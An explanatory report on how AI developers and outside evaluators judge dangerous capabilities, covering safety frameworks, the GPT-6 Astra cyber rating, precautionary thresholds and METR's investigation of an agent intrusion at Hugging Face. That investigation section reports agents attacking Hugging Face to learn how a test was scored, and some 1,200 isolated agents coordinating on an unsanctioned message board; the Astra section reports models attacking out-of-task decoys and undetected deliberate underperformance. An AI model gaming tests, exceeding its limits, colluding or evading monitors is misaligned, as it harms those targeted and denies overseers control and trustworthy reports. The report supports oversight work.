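| --- | --- |
| 0% | 92% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 100% | 47% |

Even a small chance of shared error removes much of the benefit, and it can make a unanimous vote less convincing than a split one. With a 20 percent chance of a shared judgement, a 5–0 vote in favour gives a probability of about 70 percent that the panel is right, while a 4–1 vote gives 99 percent, because the dissent shows that the reviewers weren't all following the same mistaken assumption. Real reviewers share errors less neatly than this calculation assumes, so the exact figures don't matter much, but a panel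 should report how its members voted and why.

Adding someone from a different discipline can therefore help more than adding several colleagues from the same one. If the first reviewer, a virologist, says yes, the probability is 47 percent. Four more virologists with the same blind spots would leave it there. An AI evaluator who detects the capability only 60 percent of the time and raises false alarms 20 percent of the time is a worse reviewer than any of them. But if the evaluator's errors are independent of theirs, the evaluator's yes raises the probability to 73 percent.

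People with different job titles can still make the same errors. The audiences in 1988 included people from several fields, but they all heard the same physicians and saw the same slides. A mixed panel reviewing an AI system would have the same problem if every member read only the developer's summary. Some members should see the records of individual test runs or rerun the tests themselves.

A vote can also waste specialists' knowledge. In Sverdlovsk, pathologists established how the victims had caught anthrax, interviews established where, and weather records established when. Asking meteorologists to vote on the autopsy findings would have added nothing. A panel on an AI system's biological abilities could divide the question the same way. An AI evaluator would judge whether the score was sound, a virologist whether the answers would work, and someone who had trained beginners whether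 a novice could follow them.

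## Who makes the judgement at AI developers today?

Senior executives at Anthropic and OpenAI make the final judgement about whether a model has a dangerous capability, relying mainly on advice from their own staff. Both companies also consult outside specialists, but their policies rarely require this before a decision. Executives may therefore judge an ambiguous result without an independent panel like the one in the last calculation.

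Developers publish their procedures in safety frameworks, which set out capability thresholds, the safeguards each threshold requires and the people responsible. The frameworks are company policies, but California and the European Union now attach some legal duties to them.

### Anthropic

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of Anthropic's framework promised to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026. In the version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong written argument that the risk is low. Such an argument is more honest than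 a cut-off score that nobody can justify, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads it.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model.

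They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

A Risk Report must undergo full outside review if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge whether its conclusions were right. A disputed virology result doesn't trigger a compulsory review, however uncertain Anthropic's biologists are, but the trust can ask for one. Anthropic gave it that power in April 2026.

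Deciding whether a model has crossed the research threshold requires judgement. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also crosses if AI progress doubles in pace, so that two years' progress takes one, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. If a year's progress had been equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, it would have to become equivalent to multiplying it by 81 (9²). Staff would have to estimate the old pace and the reasons for the new one, and their answer would determine whether an outsider had to check their work.

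The test for omissions is harder to evade because the officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare a report heavily redacted. At least 200 employees also see the full text and can object if the public version leaves out too much.

The compulsory outside review would usually come too late to affect the first decision. The board and the trust normally see the report after the executives have approved it. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the trust, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust begin theirs.

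Anthropic sets unusually specific qualifications for these reviewers. They need significant experience with evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and in particular must know how such evaluations can give misleading results. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them.

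Nearly all of these requirements for reviewers concern measurement knowledge and independence. Hazard knowledge is optional, since Anthropic may divide a report among reviewers by subject expertise but doesn't have to. A reviewer could meet every requirement without having used the laboratory technique in question. The procedures set no comparable qualifications for the internal experts who write the report or the executives who approve it.

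### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, describes two capability thresholds. High capability is the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability is the ability to open unprecedented new ones. Models at either threshold need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical threshold also need them during development.

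The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviews whether a model's safeguards are adequate. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company also consults subject experts inside and outside its staff. The group may seek an independent opinion from people with deep knowledge of a relevant field, such as biology, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI describes the group's members as leaders from across the company, without specifying their fields.

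A dispute arose in August 2026 over who gathers evidence for the group. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved senior members to other teams to work on areas such as cyber and biological threats. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) also treats the question as disputed.

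The two accounts are partly consistent, because both describe specialists organised by type of hazard. This arrangement could mean that reviewers know the subject better, but it could also leave them assessing work they had helped to produce. The reports don't establish which effect is stronger at OpenAI, but they do show that outsiders couldn't tell from the published framework who was reading the test results.

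In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document to explain how its practices meet legal requirements, but it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff run tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one of these levels, and the company's internal councils review and approve the response. The final decision stays inside the company, as it does at the other two developers.

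### How much the frameworks commit developers to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 developers with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice already in use on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

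The gap between best and typical practice was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Most developers used phrases such as "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit.

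These scores measure written commitments, and a company may have much better reviewers than its document suggests or may ignore a good document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they checked whether a commitment existed more than whether it was any good. They consider low scores natural in such a young field. Aviation took decades to develop its procedures, largely by investigating accidents.

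The assessment came out before Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic has since added the qualifications for outside reviewers and given the trust a veto over who they are, which answers part of the complaint about missing oversight. It hasn't done the same for the people who make the first and final judgements.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reviewed GPT-6 Astra in public over 25 days in the summer of 2026, first treating the model as possibly Critical in cybersecurity and then concluding that it was. Under the framework, a model is Critical in this area if it meets either of two conditions:

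- It can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A hardened system is one that its makers have specially strengthened against intruders.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and what it called "expert assessments". It gave no probability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

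Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, a problem other benchmarks share. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new version of the test that evaluators built from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Other people had disclosed these flaws only between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it can't have memorised from a public disclosure.

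Specialists also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control. On 1 September OpenAI rated the model Critical.

This evidence is strong, but the rating still required judgement. The first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, while the published examples come from a browser, a browser component and an operating system. Browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended programs in wide use, so an intrusion specialist might reasonably expect a model that can break them to break many others. The specialist would be inferring this from knowledge of the field, not from a test result.

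The condition also requires that the model work without human intervention. OpenAI used the looser phrase "without a person guiding each step" in its summary. A model that needed a hint every few hours would fit the summary but not the condition. OpenAI described the browser and operating system tests as expert-led, so a reader would need to know how much the experts steered the model.

OpenAI didn't name the experts or their employers in its two announcements, or mention whether any of them disagreed. The closest thing to public disagreement came from the security company Irregular, which reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, because breaking out of a browser is a different task from taking over a defended network, and people use "hardened" for different degrees of protection. Since the word appears in both of OpenAI's conditions,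 two competent teams could agree on everything Astra did and still disagree about its rating.

OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for release. One kind of test gave models decoy targets outside their assigned task, to see whether the models would attack these as OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain the limits of such results more fully. The revision added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

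The system card also reports that when testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, the software that monitors its written reasoning didn't detect it. This will make later judgements harder. Underperformance can't explain Astra's high scores in its cyber tests, but if a similar model scored low, reviewers would have to ask whether it had underperformed on purpose.

### When the evidence doesn't settle the question

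OpenAI's decision in August was a precautionary activation. Anthropic had done the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model crossed the threshold for these protections, as it had for earlier models, but it hadn't established that the model did. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks by itself, as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

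Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost every model, so developers must have some probability in mind at which they act. A simple calculation shows where that threshold should be.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability. Safeguards that turn out to be needless cost *C*, which includes delay, computing power and legitimate work that the safeguards block. A miss costs *L*, the expected harm from leaving the safeguards off when the model is dangerous. Then

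expected cost of activating = (1 − *p*) × *C*

expected cost of not activating = *p* × *L*

Activating is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If missing a dangerous capability is twenty times as bad as using safeguards needlessly, the developer should activate them once the probability that the system has the capability exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. The formula counts the downside of safeguards only when they are needless, and it assumes that they work perfectly. If they would prevent only half the harm from a miss, *L* must be halved, and the developer should wait for stronger evidence.

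| Cost of a miss compared with needless safeguards | Activate above | If safeguards prevent half the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | 67% |
| 4 times | 20% | 33% |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The formula separates two jobs that a phrase like "cannot rule out" conflates. Estimating *p* means interpreting the evidence, and people who understand measurement and the hazard are best placed to do it. Choosing how to weigh *L* against *C* means deciding how much risk to accept and who should bear it. Threat specialists can help estimate the harm, but a virologist has no special authority to decide how long to delay a useful product to make an epidemic less likely.

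Separating the probability of a dangerous capability from the harm each mistake would cause shows which disagreements affect the decision. Suppose one expert puts the probability at 8 percent and another at 40 percent. If missing a dangerous capability would be twenty times as bad as adding needless safeguards, both estimates justify safeguards, and the developer can act without resolving the disagreement. Suppose instead that two officials accept an estimate of 10 percent, but one thinks a miss would be four times as bad as needless safeguards and the other thinks twenty times. They'll reach opposite decisions, and further testing won't help unless it moves the estimate above or below both officials' thresholds for requiring safeguards.

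An executive who both judges the evidence and decides whether to delay a release can also call the evidence weak when the real objection is that a delay would be expensive. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes, the fear of missing an Iraqi bomb seems to have led some analysts to raise their estimates of the probability that Iraq was building one, when that fear was only a reason to take precautions even if the probability was low.

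Developers also have a reason to set the cut-off too high. A company pays much of the cost of its own safeguards, while most of the harm from an epidemic or a wave of intrusions would fall on other people. If a miss is twenty times as harmful to society as a false alarm, but the company counts only a tenth of that harm, it will treat a miss as only twice as bad and wait until the probability of danger exceeds 33 percent. A company may care about more than its own losses, and Anthropic and OpenAI did act without proof in all three cases, but the people who decide still work for the company that pays for the safeguards.

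The ratio each company uses is not public. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to anything measurable. "Cannot rule out" can also hide how much experts disagreed. The average estimate is 10 percent if ten experts each put the probability at 10 percent, but also if nine are sure the capability is absent and one is sure it is present. In the second case, somebody should find out what the dissenting expert saw.

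### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. But it judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons.

The two statements can both be true because the threshold requires more than significant help. Under Anthropic's July definition, a model crosses it when it can functionally replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. The definition describes a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model must enable this team to complete the whole project without that specialist, and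 the resulting weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model that saved the team months of work would not cross the threshold if the team still needed the specialist.

A model meets the lower threshold, which covers existing weapons, if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Researchers can test part of that with a trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran. Nobody can run a comparable trial for the higher threshold, because the full task is to develop a new weapon. Evaluators can test separate steps and ask specialists whether success at those steps would mean success at the full task.

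That makes the judgement depend on very few people. Those who best understand what a world-leading specialist contributes are mostly such specialists themselves. They may overestimate how hard they would be to replace, or underestimate it, as the virologists who forecast the novice trial underestimated how hard its tasks were. Anthropic's definition also makes the judgement harder by comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, so reviewers must estimate what people could do without the newer tools that many of them now use every day.

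The verdict on Mythos 5 also shows that judging that a model hasn't crossed a threshold is different from being able to rule it out. The current policy requires Anthropic to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed the threshold. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it has can sincerely answer no, but should still want safeguards applied if missing a crossing would be twenty times as bad as applying them needlessly.

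If a model passes this threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of requests, and to advise governments on detecting and responding to the most likely threats. If the model had not actually passed it, the people harmed needlessly would include legitimate biologists and chemists whose questions the system refused. Anthropic could decide that the protections were worth this harm without first declaring that the model had passed the threshold. If it published its estimate of the probability that the model had passed, and explained the harms separately, outsiders could see whether they disagreed with its science or with its tolerance for risk.

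### Can precaution replace finding out?

A developer that has already applied the safeguards has less reason to pay for research into whether they were needed. The question may go unanswered for years while the developer gives each new model the same precautionary rating as the last. Outsiders can't tell from the rating whether a danger is established or only possible. If no harm follows, they may start to see the threshold as routine and take less notice when a later rating is based on solid evidence. A year after treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, OpenAI still treated all three GPT-5.6 models that way. That may be correct, but the rating alone doesn't show how the evidence had changed.

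The Astra case is the best reply to this objection. OpenAI applied precautions on 7 August, then spent the following weeks building an uncontaminated benchmark and having specialists test the model on real software. If it had waited for proof, its staff would have spent those weeks working under weaker controls with a model that turned out to meet the Critical threshold.

The precautions took computing power and delayed work, which gave OpenAI a reason to settle the question. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the expanded monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the model use it covered. A significant number of jobs were still on hold on 18 August because OpenAI had not yet moved them to more secure systems. Some of this would have happened without the finding about Astra. OpenAI attributed its two-week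 pause in training mainly to the Hugging Face attack, and it already required the monitoring when it trained and tested its strongest models with tools. Because of the finding, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much a test is worth. Once the safeguards are on, a perfect test would let the developer remove them if they were unnecessary, which saves (1 − *p*) × *C* on average. If *p* is 10 percent, the developer should be willing to spend up to 90 percent of *C* on the test, and more if the result would also apply to later models. But if the main burden falls on outside scientists whose questions go unanswered, the developer may not count it and may never commission the test.

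Precaution is most likely to become permanent in biology. OpenAI could check Astra's attacks in weeks because an attack on a browser either works or doesn't. In biology, even a large laboratory trial can leave the answer ambiguous, as Hong and colleagues' did, and developers may have replaced the models before the results come out. A single developer may reasonably decide that such a study costs too much and comes too late. But Hong and colleagues tested three developers' models together, so developers could share the cost.

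When a developer activates safeguards as a precaution, it could also announce what evidence would lead it to withdraw them and when it will finish looking for that evidence. In its August announcement, OpenAI committed to further testing but didn't specify which results would have brought Astra back to High.

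## Can outside reviewers be both expert and independent?

Outside reviewers could check the judgements that executives at AI developers now make. But many of the people who know most about testing advanced AI work for a developer, used to work for one, or may want to. Most of the others depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Governments hold secret information about possible attackers, which they can't show to most reviewers.

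People disagree about how much these ties matter. One participant in a debate about the LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argued that expertise is rare, and that critics should point to specific bad decisions instead of inferring harm from who associates with whom. The participant took more seriously the worry that evaluators might lose access to models if they spoke out.

### What dependence does to a verdict

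The earlier calculation about panels can also compare an expert who depends on a developer with a less skilled outsider. The assumptions are the same. The system has a 10 percent chance of having the capability. An expert detects the capability 80 percent of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time when it is absent, while the outsider's rates are 60 and 20 percent. The new comparison adds a second expert who is equally skilled but reports only half of their alarms, true or false, for fear of losing access.

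If a reviewer detects the capability with probability *d* and raises false alarms with probability *f*, then

P(present | all-clear) = 0.1 × (1 − *d*) / [0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9 × (1 − *f*)]

| Reviewer | Probability after an alarm | Probability after an all-clear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent expert | 47% | 2.4% |
| Expert who withholds half of all alarms | 47% | 6.6% |
| Independent but less skilled outsider | 25% | 5.3% |

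The dependent expert's alarms are as credible as the independent expert's, because withholding half of them doesn't change the ratio of true alarms to false ones. But the dependent expert's all-clear is less informative, and if the expert withholds more than a third of alarms, it is less informative than the less skilled outsider's. These numbers are invented, but they show why it helps if reviewers can tell the public that they had to leave something out, so that readers know an all-clear may be incomplete.

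### Who could do the reviewing?

Nonprofit evaluators have the best claim to knowing how to measure AI capabilities without being on a developer's payroll. METR, for example, takes no payment for its risk assessments. It has worked on them with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so its staff can compare companies in a way that a developer's own staff can't. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments, raised over six months, which makes it less likely to need a developer's money.

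METR still needs cooperation from developers, who give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In 2025 it reviewed OpenAI's method for testing an open-weight model, and OpenAI checked the text before publication. METR (2025) reported that its conclusions stayed the same, but that it removed a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. The comparison concerned how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice to set clear criteria for its thresholds, so this small edit left readers with less evidence about whether OpenAI had taken the advice.

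METR also said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

Commercial auditors could do more of this work than a few nonprofits can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for a profession that verifies developers' safety claims using secure access to confidential information, and proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. It argues that publishing more can't replace these professionals, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. An auditing firm could also hire specialists as it needed them, as the veterans who planned biological inspections in 2004 wanted to do. The weakness of commercial auditing is that the company under review pays the auditor and can hire a more agreeable firm next time.

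Government institutes don't depend on developers for their budgets, and some of their staff can see secret intelligence about attackers. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outside assessment may be especially helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. But public funding doesn't guarantee access to models, and *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

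A government may also want its country's AI companies to succeed, or want to use their systems itself. Secret intelligence can also be unreliable, as the forged Niger papers showed. A government that bases a judgement on secret threat information should therefore let a few outsiders with security clearance check it.

Academic specialists are the most likely to have used the laboratory technique or attack method that a test involves. Both inspectors in the New York tuberculosis trial lacked this kind of knowledge. A university pays their salaries, so a developer has less power over them unless it also funds their research. Their main problem is access. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*, based on a review of seven major AI companies' policies, describes how companies can close researchers' accounts and block requests that would reveal a safety problem. A virologist with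 only public access can't judge how well a model could answer the questions it refuses.

A panel of AI evaluators and hazard specialists could also include an official with security clearance who knows what attackers already have. This is the best arrangement for an ambiguous result, because no single institution controls all the members and they are less likely to make the same mistake. It is also the hardest to organise, and a developer that chooses the members can still exclude anyone it finds inconvenient.

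### What the rules require of a reviewer

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has unusually detailed criteria. Developers can sign it as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires their evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the hazard. As a guide to technical skill, it lists three alternatives:

- a doctorate, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
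- having designed an evaluation method that is published and peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

Developers who sign the Code must also normally use independent external evaluators. These evaluators need significant expertise in the hazard, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets if asked. A developer doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

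The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, so without that exception a shortage of evaluators could block every new model. But the exception may let a developer gain from the shortage, since the developer alone decides how much weight to give the missing review.

The AI Act also created a scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office and can alert it to models that pose serious risks. The European Commission chooses the members, who must show that they have scientific or technical expertise in AI, are independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and can work diligently, accurately and objectively. These conditions cover measurement knowledge and independence well, but they don't include knowledge of fields such as virology.

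Several American states have also taken up outside assessment, including Illinois in SB 315 and California in two bills. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, based partly on the bodies' plans for keeping risk acceptable. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them. Registration makes it easier to find and discipline a bad auditor, but it doesn't show that an auditor can interpret a biological evaluation.

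Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", a description that includes no standard of competence. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators are more specific and resemble those its scaling policy sets for outside reviewers of Risk Reports.

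The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that under badly designed rules, outside assessors could miss the main ways AI causes harm, or end up protecting companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A reviewer of dangerous capabilities could fail in the same way by certifying that a developer ran the tests it promised, when nobody had checked whether they were the right tests.

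This criticism is about how to design outside review, and Miranda Bogen, one of its three authors, signed an open letter that same month calling on all leading AI companies to admit independent evaluators. A broad mandate also has a drawback, because an assessor responsible for every possible harm would need far more kinds of expertise than one asked whether a model can help someone make a virus.

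Even a qualified evaluator needs enough time. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside testers have often had far less, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5, and AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers often share a single connection to a model, with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. A weak result from a week of such testing may reflect the limited time and access more than the model's capabilities.

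### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion

After the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI gave three outside researchers an unusual chance to work in its offices, where they spent six days examining what its AI agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were METR staff. Ryan Greenblatt worked for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and was on contract to METR.

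The researchers did the work without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI could redact the report, but the researchers were able to state that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Readers can therefore give the report more weight than one that OpenAI had edited without saying so.

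The researchers found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Each of the three researchers would have had to read about eight messages a minute to get through them all in six eight-hour days. They handed much of the analysis to other AI agents instead. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt added that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

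They also had to work out why the agents had attacked. OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The three researchers inferred from the agents' messages and recorded reasoning that the agents were instead trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked. Both explanations describe agents trying to do well on a test by improper means, and neither changes what the agents had shown they could do.

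This evidence has an obvious weakness, because the agents' own records may be false. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. Suppose a share *x* of the transcripts point to one motive and a share *s* are fakes. The share of genuine transcripts that point to that motive must then lie between

(*x* − *s*) / (1 − *s*) and *x* / (1 − *s*)

If 60 percent of the transcripts pointed to a motive, for example, and 7 percent were fakes, then between 57 and 65 percent of the genuine ones pointed to it. So a few fakes can't overturn a conclusion that most records support. Undetected fakes would widen the range, though, and even a genuine transcript can be misleading about why an agent acted. The finding about motive is therefore probably an accurate description of what the agents wrote, but it is less certain that it explains why they acted.

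All three investigators had the right background for this question because their field is interpreting the behaviour of AI agents. If OpenAI had asked how difficult the attack was, or whether an ordinary company could have stopped it, the team would have needed a specialist in network intrusion.

The researchers initially had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms of the investigation extremely restrictive and compared them with the access and editorial independence of America's transport accident investigators. The commenter thought legislators should consider compelling companies to allow similar access and independence after serious incidents if they wouldn't do so voluntarily. METR also wants AI companies to log such incidents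 and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' investigations.

### The promise to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same that day.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they thought such arrangements would need to be credible, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They listed five conditions:

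- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Developers shouldn't own or govern them or give them significant other business, and no payment should depend on what they find.
- Developers should embed several organisations, "each with deep relevant technical expertise", to cover the main risks. Evaluators should be free to report how they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
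- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and developers should redact only for limited reasons and within a limited time.
- Developers shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive publishing them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They should be able to talk to employees one to one.

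The condition about disagreement would help most with ambiguous evidence. A developer that must choose several organisations and let them disagree in public can't easily present a contested result as settled. But the signatories don't define deep expertise, so a developer could meet this condition with four organisations that all know about testing AI and nothing about viruses.

The signatories offered the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of terms that others could adopt and eventually enforce. Its early users included the evaluators Transluce, METR and SecureBio. People from all three signed the letter, and all three have an interest in rules that would give evaluators more access and steadier funding. But the same rules would expose their conflicts of interest and poor methods.

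### The dismissals at OpenAI

Within weeks of Altman's promise, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak and Balesni both wrote that OpenAI cited their contact with outside organisations when it fired them. Korbak, who had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and he believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing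 its intellectual property. Wang argued that the dismissals would make remaining staff afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI rejected this account. Its research leaders said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an internal investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said the investigation had also uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. They added that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was about to sign contracts with outside assessors.

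The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. OpenAI's security team asked to see their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their messages with the outside researcher to disappear. The three said they never received a written explanation of what information they had supposedly mishandled.

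The public evidence doesn't show who is right. People may use disappearing messages to hide a leak, or as an ordinary precaution in a sensitive job, and the missing messages could have shown which. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and it could fire someone for leaking them and still support outside evaluation. But even if OpenAI had good reason for the dismissals, they can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because those employees don't know exactly what OpenAI considered off limits.

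Anthropic has tried to settle in advance what employees may share. It tells them to share information with METR's embedded staff, except for listed categories such as model architectures, the internal designs at issue in the OpenAI case. An employee who follows the list has a clear defence. But the list also prevents METR from examining designs that might make a model harder to monitor, which were one of the dismissed researchers' main worries.

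### What the evaluators received

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for evaluators:

- At the lowest tier, evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
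- At the highest tier, which METR has, they have access like that of employees and similar rights to publish.

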